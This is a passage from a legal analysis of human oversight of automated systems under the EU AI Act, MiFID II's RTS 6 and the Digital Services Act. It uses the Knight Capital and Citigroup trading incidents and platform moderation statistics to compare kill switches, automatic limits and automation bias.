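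The staff didn't specify in the footnote which rules in RTS 6 they had in mind. Extensive regulation can't be the whole explanation, because EU law also regulates banks extensively, and the Commission still put credit scoring on the list. The difference is probably the kind of harm involved. The criteria concern harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. A biased credit score can prevent a person from getting a loan or a home, whereas a faulty trading algorithm mostly causes financial losses. *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading* (Azzutti, 2024), a comparison of the two laws by a lecturer at the University of Glasgow, gives this as the main reason algorithmic trading was left off the list. The two explanations are compatible, but the staff gave only extensive regulation as a reason in the footnote.

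Trading also appears in footnote 211, which accompanies the rejected option of a separate law for each risky use of AI. The staff noted there that some sectors already had such laws, and gave drones and trading algorithms as examples. They feared that, as a general method, this would produce conflicting definitions of AI and inconsistent duties for systems covered by several laws, take a long time, and give national authorities no common forum. They did not criticise the trading rules themselves. The footnote suggests that they saw those rules as an alternative to a general AI law rather than a first draft of one.

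Adding trading to the high-risk list now would be difficult. Article 7 of the AI Act lets the Commission add high-risk uses on its own, but only within the areas that Annex III already covers. Credit scoring falls under essential private and public services, but trading hardly fits there, so the Parliament and the Council would probably have to amend the Act. Until then, a trading firm can follow Article 14 voluntarily, for instance under a code of conduct.

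### What the Commission left to the DSA

In section 5.3.2 of the impact assessment, the staff considered banning exploitative profiling and the micro-targeting (tailoring messages to people using data about them) of voters and consumers. They dropped the idea mainly because the DSA proposal had "specifically examined and targeted" these problems. They added that data protection and consumer law already dealt with much of the harm.

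The DSA proposal required platforms to label advertisements and explain the main reasons a user was seeing them, but it did not ban micro-targeting. The Parliament and the Council later added bans on profiling-based advertising to minors and on advertising that profiles people using sensitive data, such as their political opinions.

The staff also left elections off the high-risk list. In footnote 237, they considered elections and political campaigns covered by two proposals, the DSA and a regulation on the privacy of electronic communications. The privacy regulation never became law, and in 2025 the Commission announced plans to withdraw it. Leaving trading off the list was safer because RTS 6 was already in force, whereas the legislators could still change or abandon both proposals.

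In June 2023 the Parliament put elections back on the list of high-risk uses. Its amendment 739 covers AI systems intended to influence the outcome of a vote or how people cast their votes, but exempts tools for organising a campaign behind the scenes (European Parliament, 2024). This item is in the final Act, so a program that picks the message most likely to change each voter's mind is high-risk, and Article 14 applies to it. The social network's software that decides who sees the message in their feed is not high-risk unless somebody intends it to sway the vote.

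The 2026 amendments moved the boundary between the AI Act and the DSA again. They ban AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material. A recital of the amending regulation lists safeguards that the EU expects providers to consider, including content filters and "notice and action mechanisms", which is also the heading of the DSA's Article 16 on reporting illegal content. The term is older than the DSA, though, and the safeguard lets outsiders report misuse rather than having staff supervise the system.

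### The amendment on recommender systems

Recommender systems choose and rank what each user sees, such as the next video or the order of posts in a feed. The Parliament's amendment 740 would have classified them as high-risk on social media platforms that the Commission had designated as very large. It covered only recommendations of user-posted content, so it left out moderation filters, search engines and product suggestions in online shops.

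The Parliament argued in a recital in amendment 73 that very large platforms can strongly influence public opinion, elections and safety online, so their recommender systems should meet the AI Act's technical requirements, including human oversight. It also wanted the authorities that enforce the DSA to enforce this part of the AI Act.

Article 14 would then have required a platform to design its feed so that people could monitor it, understand its limitations and halt it. If the feed began to push self-harm videos to teenagers, staff might have switched it to showing posts in date order. Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, and Article 38 requires very large ones to offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling. Very large platforms must also consider their recommender systems when they assess and reduce systemic risks.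 These duties inform users and make the company review the system, but none gives an employee the power to stop it.

The negotiators worked from the Commission's, the Parliament's and the Council's texts, which Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) set side by side. The Council had not asked for the item on recommender systems, and the final Annex III omits it. No official document explains why. The most likely reason is that the DSA already covered recommender systems, but the Parliament may have given up the item in exchange for something it wanted more.

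The final Act also reversed the Parliament's proposed relationship between the two laws. Under the Parliament's recital, compliance with the AI Act "should enable" very large platforms to meet their risk duties under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA. Under Recital 118 of the final Act, AI systems and models built into very large platforms or search engines are subject to the DSA's risk-management framework. The corresponding AI Act duties "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

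The presumption in recital 118 probably has only a marginal effect on human oversight. The recital is one of those on general-purpose models, the large models that companies adapt for many purposes, so the duties that correspond most closely to the DSA's are to assess and reduce the systemic risks of such models. The DSA has no general duty of human oversight, so little in it corresponds to Article 14. A recital also can't remove a duty that an article imposes. If a very large platform used AI to rank job applicants, it would be hard to argue that its annual risk assessment under the DSA replaced a trained overseer.

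### Deemed compliance for financial institutions

Because credit scoring is on the AI Act's high-risk list, the drafters could not leave it entirely to banking law. But they let financial institutions meet some of the Act's duties through rules those institutions already follow.

Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and checking their AI systems. A financial institution is deemed to have one if it complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial law, but it must still set up the parts on risk management, monitoring the system after launch and reporting serious incidents. Article 26 contains a similar clause on the deployer's duty to monitor the system, which applies to financial institutions "subject to requirements regarding their internal governance" (quoted from Springlex, an unofficial copy of the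 Act).

Articles 18 and 19 give financial institutions less relief. A provider that is a financial institution must keep the same technical documentation and automatic logs as any other provider, but it keeps them as part of its records under financial law. Article 26 applies the same rule to logs kept by deployers that are financial institutions.

In the 2021 proposal these clauses covered only banks. They referred to Article 74 of the 2013 banking directive, which requires clear lines of responsibility, effective risk management processes and adequate internal controls. The Council's position of December 2022 extended the clauses to other financial institutions subject to their own governance rules, while the Parliament kept the reference to banks. The final Act follows the Council's position. By then both institutions also wanted life and health insurance on the high-risk list, so a concession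 for banks alone would have been hard to defend to insurers.

The wider clauses also cover investment firms, whose governance rules are partly in MiFID II. This brings trading law into the AI Act, but not for trading itself, because a trading algorithm is not a high-risk system and so the firm has no AI Act duty to monitor it. The clauses matter if the firm uses a high-risk system for something else, such as recruitment. Article 26 does not limit the concession to financial uses, so the firm could claim that its governance arrangements cover the monitoring of a hiring tool. Its supervisor could reply that sound governance includes checking the tool.

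The AI Act does not defer to financial law on human oversight. The clauses leave in place the duty to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as well as the design requirements in Article 14. A bank therefore can't rely on its internal controls instead of naming someone to oversee a credit-scoring model.

In its December 2021 opinion on the proposal, the European Central Bank, which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, welcomed the effort to fit the new duties into existing banking supervision. But it asked the legislators to make clear that it would not become a market surveillance authority, since its job is to keep banks sound, not to check products for risks to health or fundamental rights. Under the final Act, national financial supervisors normally take that role for AI systems directly connected with financial services, and they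 pass relevant findings to the European Central Bank.

The European Central Bank also suggested that simple credit-scoring methods, such as logistic regression or decision trees, should not count as high-risk if people supervised them and their effect on the assessment was minor. The legislators did not adopt this exception. It would have made human supervision a reason to exempt a system from the rules on human oversight, an idea the Commission also rejected in its 2026 draft guidelines.

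The industry mostly complained about scope. Banking associations wanted a narrower definition of AI, so that the Act would not cover statistical models they had used for decades. The Commission's proposal had included "statistical approaches" in an annex of AI techniques. The Parliament voted to delete that annex, and the final Act has no such list. Insurance Europe, the European insurers' association, opposed adding insurance to the high-risk list, but life and health insurance stayed on it.

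### One bank, three systems

A bank might build its own credit-scoring model for consumer loans, buy a trading algorithm, and use a filter to delete abusive posts from its customer forum. All three might use the same kind of machine learning, but different laws govern how people must oversee them.

| | Credit-scoring model | Trading algorithm | Forum filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk under the AI Act? | Yes | No | No |
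| Main rules on human involvement | Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act from 2 December 2027; data protection and consumer credit law | Article 17 of MiFID II and RTS 6 | DSA |
| Must staff be able to stop it? | Yes, once the AI Act's duties apply | Yes, and cancel its unexecuted orders | No |
| Must a person review individual results? | If the customer asks, in many cases | Only to release a blocked order | If a user complains and the forum counts as an online platform |
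| Usual supervisor | National financial supervisor | National securities supervisor | National authority for digital services |

The bank is both provider and deployer of the credit-scoring model, so it must design the model for human oversight, appoint the people who oversee it and carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. A model used only to detect fraud would not be high-risk. The Commission had proposed an exception for small providers that built a system for their own use, but the Parliament replaced it with the one for fraud detection.

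The AI Act's oversight duties do not yet apply to the model, so the customers it assesses depend on other laws. The GDPR's right to human intervention may help them. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The 2023 consumer credit directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, lets consumers ask for an explanation and a human review when a lender has assessed them automatically. These laws can help a rejected customer get an individual decision reviewed, but they don't require anyone to monitor the model.

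MiFID II applies Article 17 to banks when they provide investment services or trade on their own account, so a bank is responsible for a trading algorithm it buys. The AI Act's deemed-compliance clauses are irrelevant here because the Act's high-risk requirements don't apply to the algorithm.

Because the bank stores what customers post on its forum, it has the DSA duties of a hosting service. If the public can read the forum, it may also be an online platform, in which case the rule on complaints applies. The bank could avoid that rule if the forum were only a minor feature that couldn't exist without its main service. The forum is far too small for the duty to assess systemic risks to apply.

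Suppose a faulty software update hits all three systems in 2028. If the trading algorithm starts sending wrong orders, the firm's monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds, and staff must be able to cancel any orders that haven't been executed. If the credit model starts rejecting every applicant under 25, its overseers must be able to notice and stop it, but the AI Act sets no deadline. The bank must suspend the model if it has reason to think the model endangers people's rights. If the filter deletes every post that mentions mortgages, no rule requires anyone to be able to switch it off. The people who wrote the posts receive explanations and may be able to complain.

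Some of a bank's systems come under none of these oversight rules. Software that recommends investments to customers is not on the high-risk list, and if it only gives advice, it is not algorithmic trading either. Ghetti, Novelli and colleagues point out in *Why Europe Needs a ‘MiFID III’ for the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the AI Act covers credit scoring but not investment advice or portfolio management. MiFID II makes the bank responsible for ensuring that its advice suits the customer, and using software doesn't reduce that responsibility. But it doesn't require the bank to have someone with the skills and authority to monitor and stop the software.

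### Should the AI Act's requirements extend to trading?

Azzutti argues that the gap also matters for trading, because firms now use opaque systems that learn from data and may manipulate markets in ways nobody intended. He compares what the AI Act and the trading rules require on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency and human oversight, and finds the AI Act more detailed on all five, although he calls the risk controls in both laws extensive.

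The result depends partly on which trading rules one counts. Azzutti cites RTS 6 on risk controls, staff knowledge and the kill functionality, but for documentation he relies on Article 17(2) of MiFID II, which covers only what a firm must tell its supervisor. In a shorter version, *The Hare-Tortoise Race in Law & Technology*, he compares the AI Act with Article 17(2) alone. That paragraph contains little detail, so the comparison makes the AI Act look more detailed.

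His conclusion holds best for data once RTS 6 is fully taken into account. The AI Act requires the data used to train a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and RTS 6 has no equivalent requirement. His conclusion also holds for documentation, but less strongly. RTS 6 requires a record of every software change and a yearly validation report, but not the full description of a system's purpose, components and design that the AI Act requires.

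On human oversight, RTS 6 goes further than Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act on staffing, independence, alerts and the withdrawal of outputs. The AI Act requires more understanding from overseers, who must be able to interpret the output and remain aware of automation bias. Azzutti calls the Act's approach to oversight more detailed, pointing to the documents that providers must prepare, whereas a trading firm need only describe its oversight in detail if the supervisor asks. Those documents help a supervisor check on oversight, but they don't give the person overseeing the system any more control.

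Azzutti also writes that the AI Act's requirements on risk management are "largely modelled after Article 17 of MiFID II" and that its approach to oversight "draws inspiration from algorithmic trading regulation". He cites no drafting document for either statement, and the Commission traced both requirements to its expert group. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices is also a closer source for the risk management requirements. Both that regulation and Article 9 of the AI Act describe risk management as a "continuous iterative process" throughout the lifecycle, while Article 17 of MiFID II contains neither that phrase nor a reference to a lifecycle.

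He proposes that regulators grade each AI trading system on the methods it uses, what it can do in the market, and how much damage it could cause. A program that only forecasts prices for a human trader would score low. A neural network that forecasts, decides and trades by itself would score high and face requirements like those for high-risk systems. He opposes classing every AI trading system as high-risk because the systems differ in risk, blanket rules would raise costs and drive out smaller competitors, and supervisors have limited resources.

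Azzutti calls this a preliminary idea and accepts that ranking the systems would be hard. One difficulty is that an opaque method isn't always more dangerous. A simple program with a missing limit can flood an exchange with orders, while a neural network with a tight price collar may do little harm. Regulators would have to give the possible damage more weight than the method, and pre-trade controls already limit damage whatever the method.

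Ghetti and colleagues would rather revise MiFID II than add investment services to the AI Act's list. They consider the list too blunt for financial markets and expect it to worsen existing tensions between the AI Act and financial law. Their proposed "MiFID III" would turn ESMA guidance into binding rules on testing, traceability and oversight. Their criticism that MiFID II leaves AI to non-binding guidance is fair for investment advice but overstated for trading. RTS 6 already requires testing, monitoring and record-keeping for trading, although it has no rules on training data or on how explainable a model must be.

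Both proposals would cover software vendors, which the trading rules do not. Azzutti suggests extending the relevant requirements to companies that supply trading systems or significant parts of them, and Ghetti and colleagues list the absence of developers as one of MiFID II's failings. If a duty like Article 14 applied to vendors, they would have to build the algorithm so that the firm's staff could interpret and halt it. The firm could remain fully responsible for its trading, as RTS 6 requires.

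## Speed and volume: when a person cannot step in in time

Even if vendors had to build trading algorithms that staff could interpret and halt, staff would still need time to notice a problem, work out what the system is doing, decide to act and reach the control. If the system does its damage in less time than that, the power to intervene is of little use.

Speed and volume keep people from stepping in in time for different reasons. A trading algorithm can complete thousands of orders before anyone has read the first alert, and hiring more people barely helps because they can't read it any faster. A moderator could judge almost any single post in a few minutes, but a large platform makes over a million decisions a day, so hiring more moderators would help but would be expensive.

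### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 a software fault made it buy and sell shares that neither the firm nor its customers wanted. The fault lasted about 45 minutes and cost Knight more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case brought by the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

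To prepare for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, Knight wrote new code for its order router, the program that splits customers' parent orders into child orders and sends them to exchanges. The code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Knight also reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician then copied the new code to the router's eight servers but missed one, and Knight did not require a second person to check.

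Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the software without testing whether Power Peg still worked. When the new orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, they switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer registered that it had filled the parent orders. The router turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 trades a second.

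Knight had received warnings. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it cost money. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The previous October, Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data in live trading. Knight fixed that desk's system without checking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

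When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an internal account. The account held trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the positions came from. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not show the limits that applied and lagged when trading was heavy. The technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made them run Power Peg as well.

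### What a stop button would have changed

The SEC criticised Knight for having no procedure to halt the router and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, but it did not find that staff lacked the means to disconnect the router. The technology team tried to repair it first. Someone who doesn't know the cause of a problem has good reason to hesitate before cutting off a business that handles a tenth of the market.

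A faster decision would have prevented most of Knight's unwanted trades, but not all of them. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold without owning them. At an even pace, these positions would have grown by about $150 million a minute. Someone who pressed a stop button after one minute would then have prevented almost 98% of the trades but still left Knight with about $150 million in shares to unwind. The kill functionality that RTS 6 now requires would not have reversed those trades, because it cancels only unexecuted orders.

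The account where the positions accumulated had a limit of $2 million. At the same average pace, they would have passed it in about a second. But Knight had not linked the limit to the software that sent orders, so trading continued. If it had, the router could have stopped before anyone looked at a screen, and staff could have searched for the cause without losing more money.

When a system causes harm at a steady rate, the total harm equals that rate multiplied by the time people take to respond, unless an automatic limit caps it. Training and better screens shorten the response, but when unwanted positions build up at $150 million a minute, even a very good response time of ten seconds leaves $25 million of them. A kill switch is therefore a poor substitute for automatic limits on fast systems, though it remains useful when a fault stays below the limits or the limits fail.

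Limits can fail too. Knight capped the price of its orders, but the cap did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 orders that caused the trouble. A US rule had required automatic controls on market access since 2011. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the agency's first case under that rule.

The order became public seven months before the EU adopted MiFID II and more than seven years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The AI Act's drafters could therefore have learned from Knight that people may see a fault and have the power to stop it, yet still not do so in time. But the impact assessment contains no such lesson from trading.

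### How much time moderators have

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, counted 630 million statements of reasons that eight large social media platforms sent to the EU's public database in the second half of 2025. That is about 40 a second, which gives a rough idea of the time available per decision. TikTok reported the most decisions taken on a platform's own initiative under its own rules, at 258.7 million. In 91% of TikTok's statements, software alone detected the content and decided what to do about it.

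According to Social Media Today, a trade publication, the number of TikTok moderators for the EU fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026. The latter figure was 64 more than in the previous half-year, which implies 3,674 moderators in the second half of 2025. The estimates below assume that each moderator worked 1,000 hours (125 eight-hour days) and spent all of that time on the decisions listed.

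| What TikTok's moderators would have to check | Decisions in six months | Average time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision on its own initiative | 258.7 million | 51 seconds |
| Only the 9% that software did not make alone | 23.3 million | 9.5 minutes |
| The same 9% and every complaint | 38.4 million | Just under 6 minutes |
| Every decision about Danish users, with only the Danish-speaking moderators | 2.3 million | 17 seconds |

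The complaints and the Danish staff numbers come from the Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study of the same reports. TikTok received about 2.5 million complaints a month and had 11 moderators who spoke Danish, or seven per million Danish users. The last row assumes that Danish users' posts lead to decisions at the EU average rate and that each decision needs a Danish speaker, though many videos would not need one.

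All these averages probably overstate the time moderators have for each post. They leave out breaks, training and, above all, the posts that moderators review and leave up, which are not counted as decisions. The Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati also points out that few reports state whether moderators work full-time or only a few hours a month. However, TikTok sent the public database only 169 million statements for the decisions in the first row, and using that lower figure would raise the average from 51 seconds to 78.

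Even so, the estimate implies that TikTok's moderators could spend several minutes, rather than a few seconds, on each case that software leaves to them, unless reviewing posts that stay up takes most of their time. They could not carefully recheck everything the software decides, because that would leave them 51 seconds per decision, too little for posts whose meaning depends on context, and no time for complaints.

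Facebook and Instagram took about 228 million such decisions in the same six months. Meta, which owns both, cut its EU moderators from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its next report, according to Social Media Today. If the number of decisions stays the same, the average time per decision falls from two minutes to about a minute and a half, on the same assumptions. Meta has said that it plans to replace some of its moderators with AI.

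Volume also makes faults harder to notice. According to Social Media Today, TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were correct. If that rate holds for all the decisions software made alone, about 5.6 million were wrong, or 31,000 a day. Knight's staff saw an account grow rapidly within minutes of the opening, but 31,000 mistakes a day would look like normal operation on TikTok's monitoring screens.

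People can still oversee such a system by checking samples. A random sample of 1,000 automated decisions would contain about 24 mistakes at TikTok's reported rate, and one person could check it in a working week at two minutes per decision. If the error rate doubled, the next sample would contain about 48 mistakes, too many to put down to chance. But a sample drawn from the whole EU might include only one Maltese post, so a platform would need separate samples to find faults in small languages. A weekly sample would also detect a bad rule only after it had been deleting posts for days. *Trading nuance for scale*, a study of 439 million statements of reasons, found that platforms apply most decisions automatically and uniformly across the EU, so a bad rule would probably affect every country at once.

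For many decisions, a platform could wait for a person to review the case. Trujillo and colleagues found that Pinterest's decisions came a median of 372 days after the user posted the content. After that long, giving a moderator another day to check doubtful cases would make little difference. Waiting is far more dangerous with a live video of an attack, because people may copy and share the footage within minutes.

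### How the three laws deal with lack of time

RTS 6 requires automatic limits on orders and people to set them, watch for faults and decide on exceptions. A limit on repeated execution would have stopped Knight's eighth server if Knight had set it low enough. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), firms should keep a running total of child orders, which would have stopped the server too. ESMA also expects firms to write down in advance what they will do after repeated blocks or other alerts. They might stop an algorithm for one client, share or market, or stop it altogether. Staff with such a plan can skip much of the deliberation that cost Knight so much money.

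The system depends on firms choosing sensible limits, because a limit set far above normal trading gives people little more time to step in than no limit at all. When national supervisors examined pre-trade controls in 2024, they found that most firms had built them into their trading, but that firms often applied and governed them differently, in ways that were "not always robust".

The DSA relies on people checking the system's work afterwards. It sets no limit on how many posts a filter may remove before a person has to check them, and no minimum number of moderators. The European Parliament's question to the Commission, *Lay-off of TikTok’s entire content moderation team in the Netherlands*, concerned the dismissal of 300 moderators in a country with 5.7 million users. Virkkunen (2025) confirmed in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*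 that the DSA has no specific rules on moderation resources and allows platforms to automate moderation.

Complaints do correct many mistakes. Users contested 165 million moderation decisions in two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to Commission figures that Agence Europe reported in February 2026. But in each of those nearly 50 million cases, a user first had to find out about the decision and object to it, and a news photograph restored after two days is out of date. Outsiders, such as researchers who monitor the public database for faulty rules, can't act much sooner. TikTok's statements reached the database a median of 17.6 days after the decision.

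A platform could borrow the solution used in trading. If a new rule deleted more than, say, 10,000 posts in an hour, the software could send further matches to moderators until someone had checked a sample and switched automatic deletion back on. The Commission might treat this as a reasonable measure against systemic risk for very large platforms under Article 35 of the DSA, but no article mentions it.

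The AI Act leaves more to the provider. Article 14 requires a stop function and oversight measures in proportion to the risk, but does not mention automatic limits. Recital 73 does. Under the recital, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has built-in operational constraints that it cannot override and that it responds to the human operator. This is the Act's nearest equivalent to a hard block, but a hard block also binds the trader. The recital covers only what the system can override, so a deployer might be free to raise the limit whenever it got in the way. The recital also imposes no duty and names no types of limit, whereas RTS 6 lists the types a firm needs.

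### Whether an unusable stop button would comply

Suppose an electricity network uses AI to disconnect districts when demand threatens to exceed supply, a safety function that would probably make the system high-risk. A fault makes it disconnect another district of 2,000 homes every second. The control room has a working stop button, but the operator needs 40 seconds to see the alert, rule out a real shortage and press it. By then 80,000 homes have no power. The company, as deployer, could argue that it bought a system with the required button, trained its operators and followed the instructions.

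A provider could argue that it complies with the wording of Article 14(4)(e) because the operator has the required stop button, which prevents the blackout from spreading further. The article sets no deadline, although the EU had already set one in RTS 6, which requires alerts within five seconds. The overseers' abilities also need only be "appropriate and proportionate". The provider could add that software which reacts in milliseconds is useful because people are too slow, and that the Act deals with faults in such software mainly through its accuracy and robustness requirements.

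However, Article 14(1) requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and under Article 14(2) the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the list that includes the stop button begins "For the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3". The button is therefore a means to effective oversight, and having one does not prove that oversight is effective. If no operator can act quickly enough, the provider has to give people control in some other way. For example, it could let the software disconnect up to five districts, or 10,000 homes, and require an operator's approval for more. That limit would count as a measure "built" into the system under Article 14(3), a reading that recital 73 supports.

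The stricter reading fits the text better, because the other makes the word "effectively" almost meaningless for fast systems. However, the stricter reading does not settle how strict the limit must be. In a real shortage, pausing after five districts might let the whole network collapse, so the provider would have to weigh the harm from a fault against the harm from waiting. The draft standard's clauses on reaction time may give providers a method for this once the standard is final.

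Most uses on the high-risk list are slower, so providers have less excuse for leaving a person no time to step in. A tool that rejects job applicants could hold its rejection emails for a day, which would give a recruiter time to check a sample and stop the batch. A lender could do the same with most loan refusals. When a short delay does so little harm, a stop button that works only after the emails have gone out is hard to defend as proportionate.

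A deployer's duty to suspend a system depends partly on what it knows. If the network company runs a drill and finds that its operators need 40 seconds to step in, it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people, and Article 26 of the AI Act then requires it to suspend the system. RTS 6 requires trading firms to test their kill functionality every year, but Article 26 does not expressly require a drill. A company that never holds one may not learn that its operators cannot step in in time until there is a blackout.

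## Automation bias: named in the AI Act, but is it addressed?

An operator who has plenty of time can still accept a wrong output without checking it. This is automation bias, which Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act describes as a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output.

### What counts as automation bias

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it among doctors using decision-support software, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system did not flag. A recruiter makes an error of commission by rejecting a good applicant because a hiring tool gave them a low score, and an error of omission by overlooking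 an applicant's lack of a forklift licence because the tool didn't flag it.

The Act's definition fits errors of commission better because it concerns relying on an output, and in the second case the tool produced no warning to rely on. A court could still count the missing warning as part of the tool's output.

Relying on a system is a bias only when the reliance is excessive. Suppose a hiring tool sorts 95 of 100 applicants correctly and a recruiter working alone sorts 80 correctly. A recruiter who always follows the tool makes five mistakes instead of 20, and so has good reason to trust it. The trust becomes excessive when the recruiter follows the tool despite evidence that it is wrong, such as a CV listing a licence that the tool marked as missing. Researchers therefore measure how often people adopt correct advice when their own answer was wrong, and how often they keep a correct answer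 when the advice is wrong. Someone who always accepts the advice scores 100% on the first measure and zero on the second.

Alert fatigue has the opposite effect to automation bias. After many false alarms, people ignore a system even when it is right. Warning staff about automation bias does not help with this and may make it worse, because the warning encourages them to discount the system's alerts.

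Lack of time is a separate problem. A moderator with 17 seconds for each video may accept the filter's decision despite knowing that it could be wrong, and having fewer videos to review would help more than training on automation bias. Time pressure might also make people more inclined to trust a machine, but the evidence is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, cites some experiments in which people under time pressure relied more on automation and others in which they relied on it less.

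### The Citigroup order of 2 May 2022

On a bank holiday morning in May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London investment firm meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered a basket worth $444 billion. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) later fined the firm. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe the events almost minute by minute. Although the UK had left the EU, the regulators applied rules that closely follow Article 17 of MiFID II.

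The order-entry screen let traders enter the size of a basket as either a sum of money or a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field, and each unit was worth $7,684.40. The trader then confirmed the size by looking at a single figure, which normally showed the basket's value. A data feed was down that morning, and the software had replaced the missing price with minus one, so the figure read minus 58 million. It looked like the number the trader expected, and the trader clicked "Execute". Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

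A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, 65 from hard blocks and the rest from soft blocks. It showed 18 lines at a time, so reading the whole list meant going through 40 screens, but the trader could dismiss every soft warning with one click, without scrolling. The only warning about the basket's total size was at the bottom, and it gave no amount because of the missing data. The trader clicked "Override soft warnings", then clicked "OK" on a second pop-up that showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion. The trading algorithm began processing the orders at 08:56:40, so the trader can't have spent more than 40 seconds on the two pop-ups together.

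| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The algorithmic trading system refused part of it, because of missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The same system suspended part of it after trading had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest could go on trading until the trader cancelled it | 42 | $24.6 billion |

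Automatic controls thus stopped or suspended 94% of the basket by value, although many of the suspended orders had already sold some shares. The controls would have caught more if the firm had set them better. One hard block allowed up to $2 billion for each company's shares, 34 times what the trader had meant to sell in total. A hard block on the total value of a basket would have cancelled everything. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the firm had never introduced it in London. Another control suspended trading in a share whose price had moved by 15%. The firm had raised that limit from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

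The staff responsible for monitoring the orders did not stop them. The usual team was on leave, and another desk had taken over at 08:48. Within six seconds of the start, that desk received 284 alerts about very large orders and escalated none of them. As share prices fell across Europe, its staff called other trading desks and searched the news for the cause. A separate monitoring team, whose system had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket.

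The trader had found the mistake alone, when a risk screen at 09:07 showed a large and growing short position instead of the expected long one. It took several attempts, until 09:10:30, to cancel the order. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares outside the UK had fallen by just over 4% within five minutes. The firm lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator.

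Only the trader's first check looks like automation bias, because the trader trusted one automated figure although others on the screen contradicted it. But that figure also matched what the trader already believed, so confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for one's existing view, explains the mistake about as well.

The trader overrode pop-up warnings that were correct, which is the reverse of over-reliance. Alert fatigue may have played a part, but the FCA doesn't report how often traders at the firm saw such lists of warnings. The covering desk also failed to act on correct alerts. The separate monitoring team's mistake comes closer to an error of omission, because its staff missed what their system did not show them. But nobody has shown that they had other information that should have made them doubt the system.

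Poor design explains much more than automation bias does. The FCA criticised the missing hard block, the loose limits, the understaffed monitoring and a pop-up that gave traders no reason to "pause, reflect" and review the order. Its notice does not mention automation bias. The PRA had repeatedly told the firm since 2018 that its trading controls were weak. In May 2018, the desk that later covered the monitoring overlooked an alert on a screen that did not rank alerts by size, in an incident that cost $2.7 million. A hard block on the basket's total value would have worked whatever the trader believed, while a course on automation bias would have done little for a trader facing 711 warnings in one list.

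### How the bias got into the Act

The Citigroup order can't have inspired Article 14(4)(b), because the Commission had mentioned automation bias in its draft a year earlier. Regulators published their findings on the order only after negotiators had agreed on the AI Act. Knight Capital was the best-known trading failure before the draft, but it involved staff not reading warnings rather than trusting a machine too much.

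The term "automation bias" doesn't seem to come from the trading or platform laws either. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that, to their knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to explicitly mention a cognitive bias. If they are right, MiFID II, RTS 6 and the DSA do not name automation bias. Some of the trading rules still protect against it, because hard blocks limit the damage from misplaced trust.

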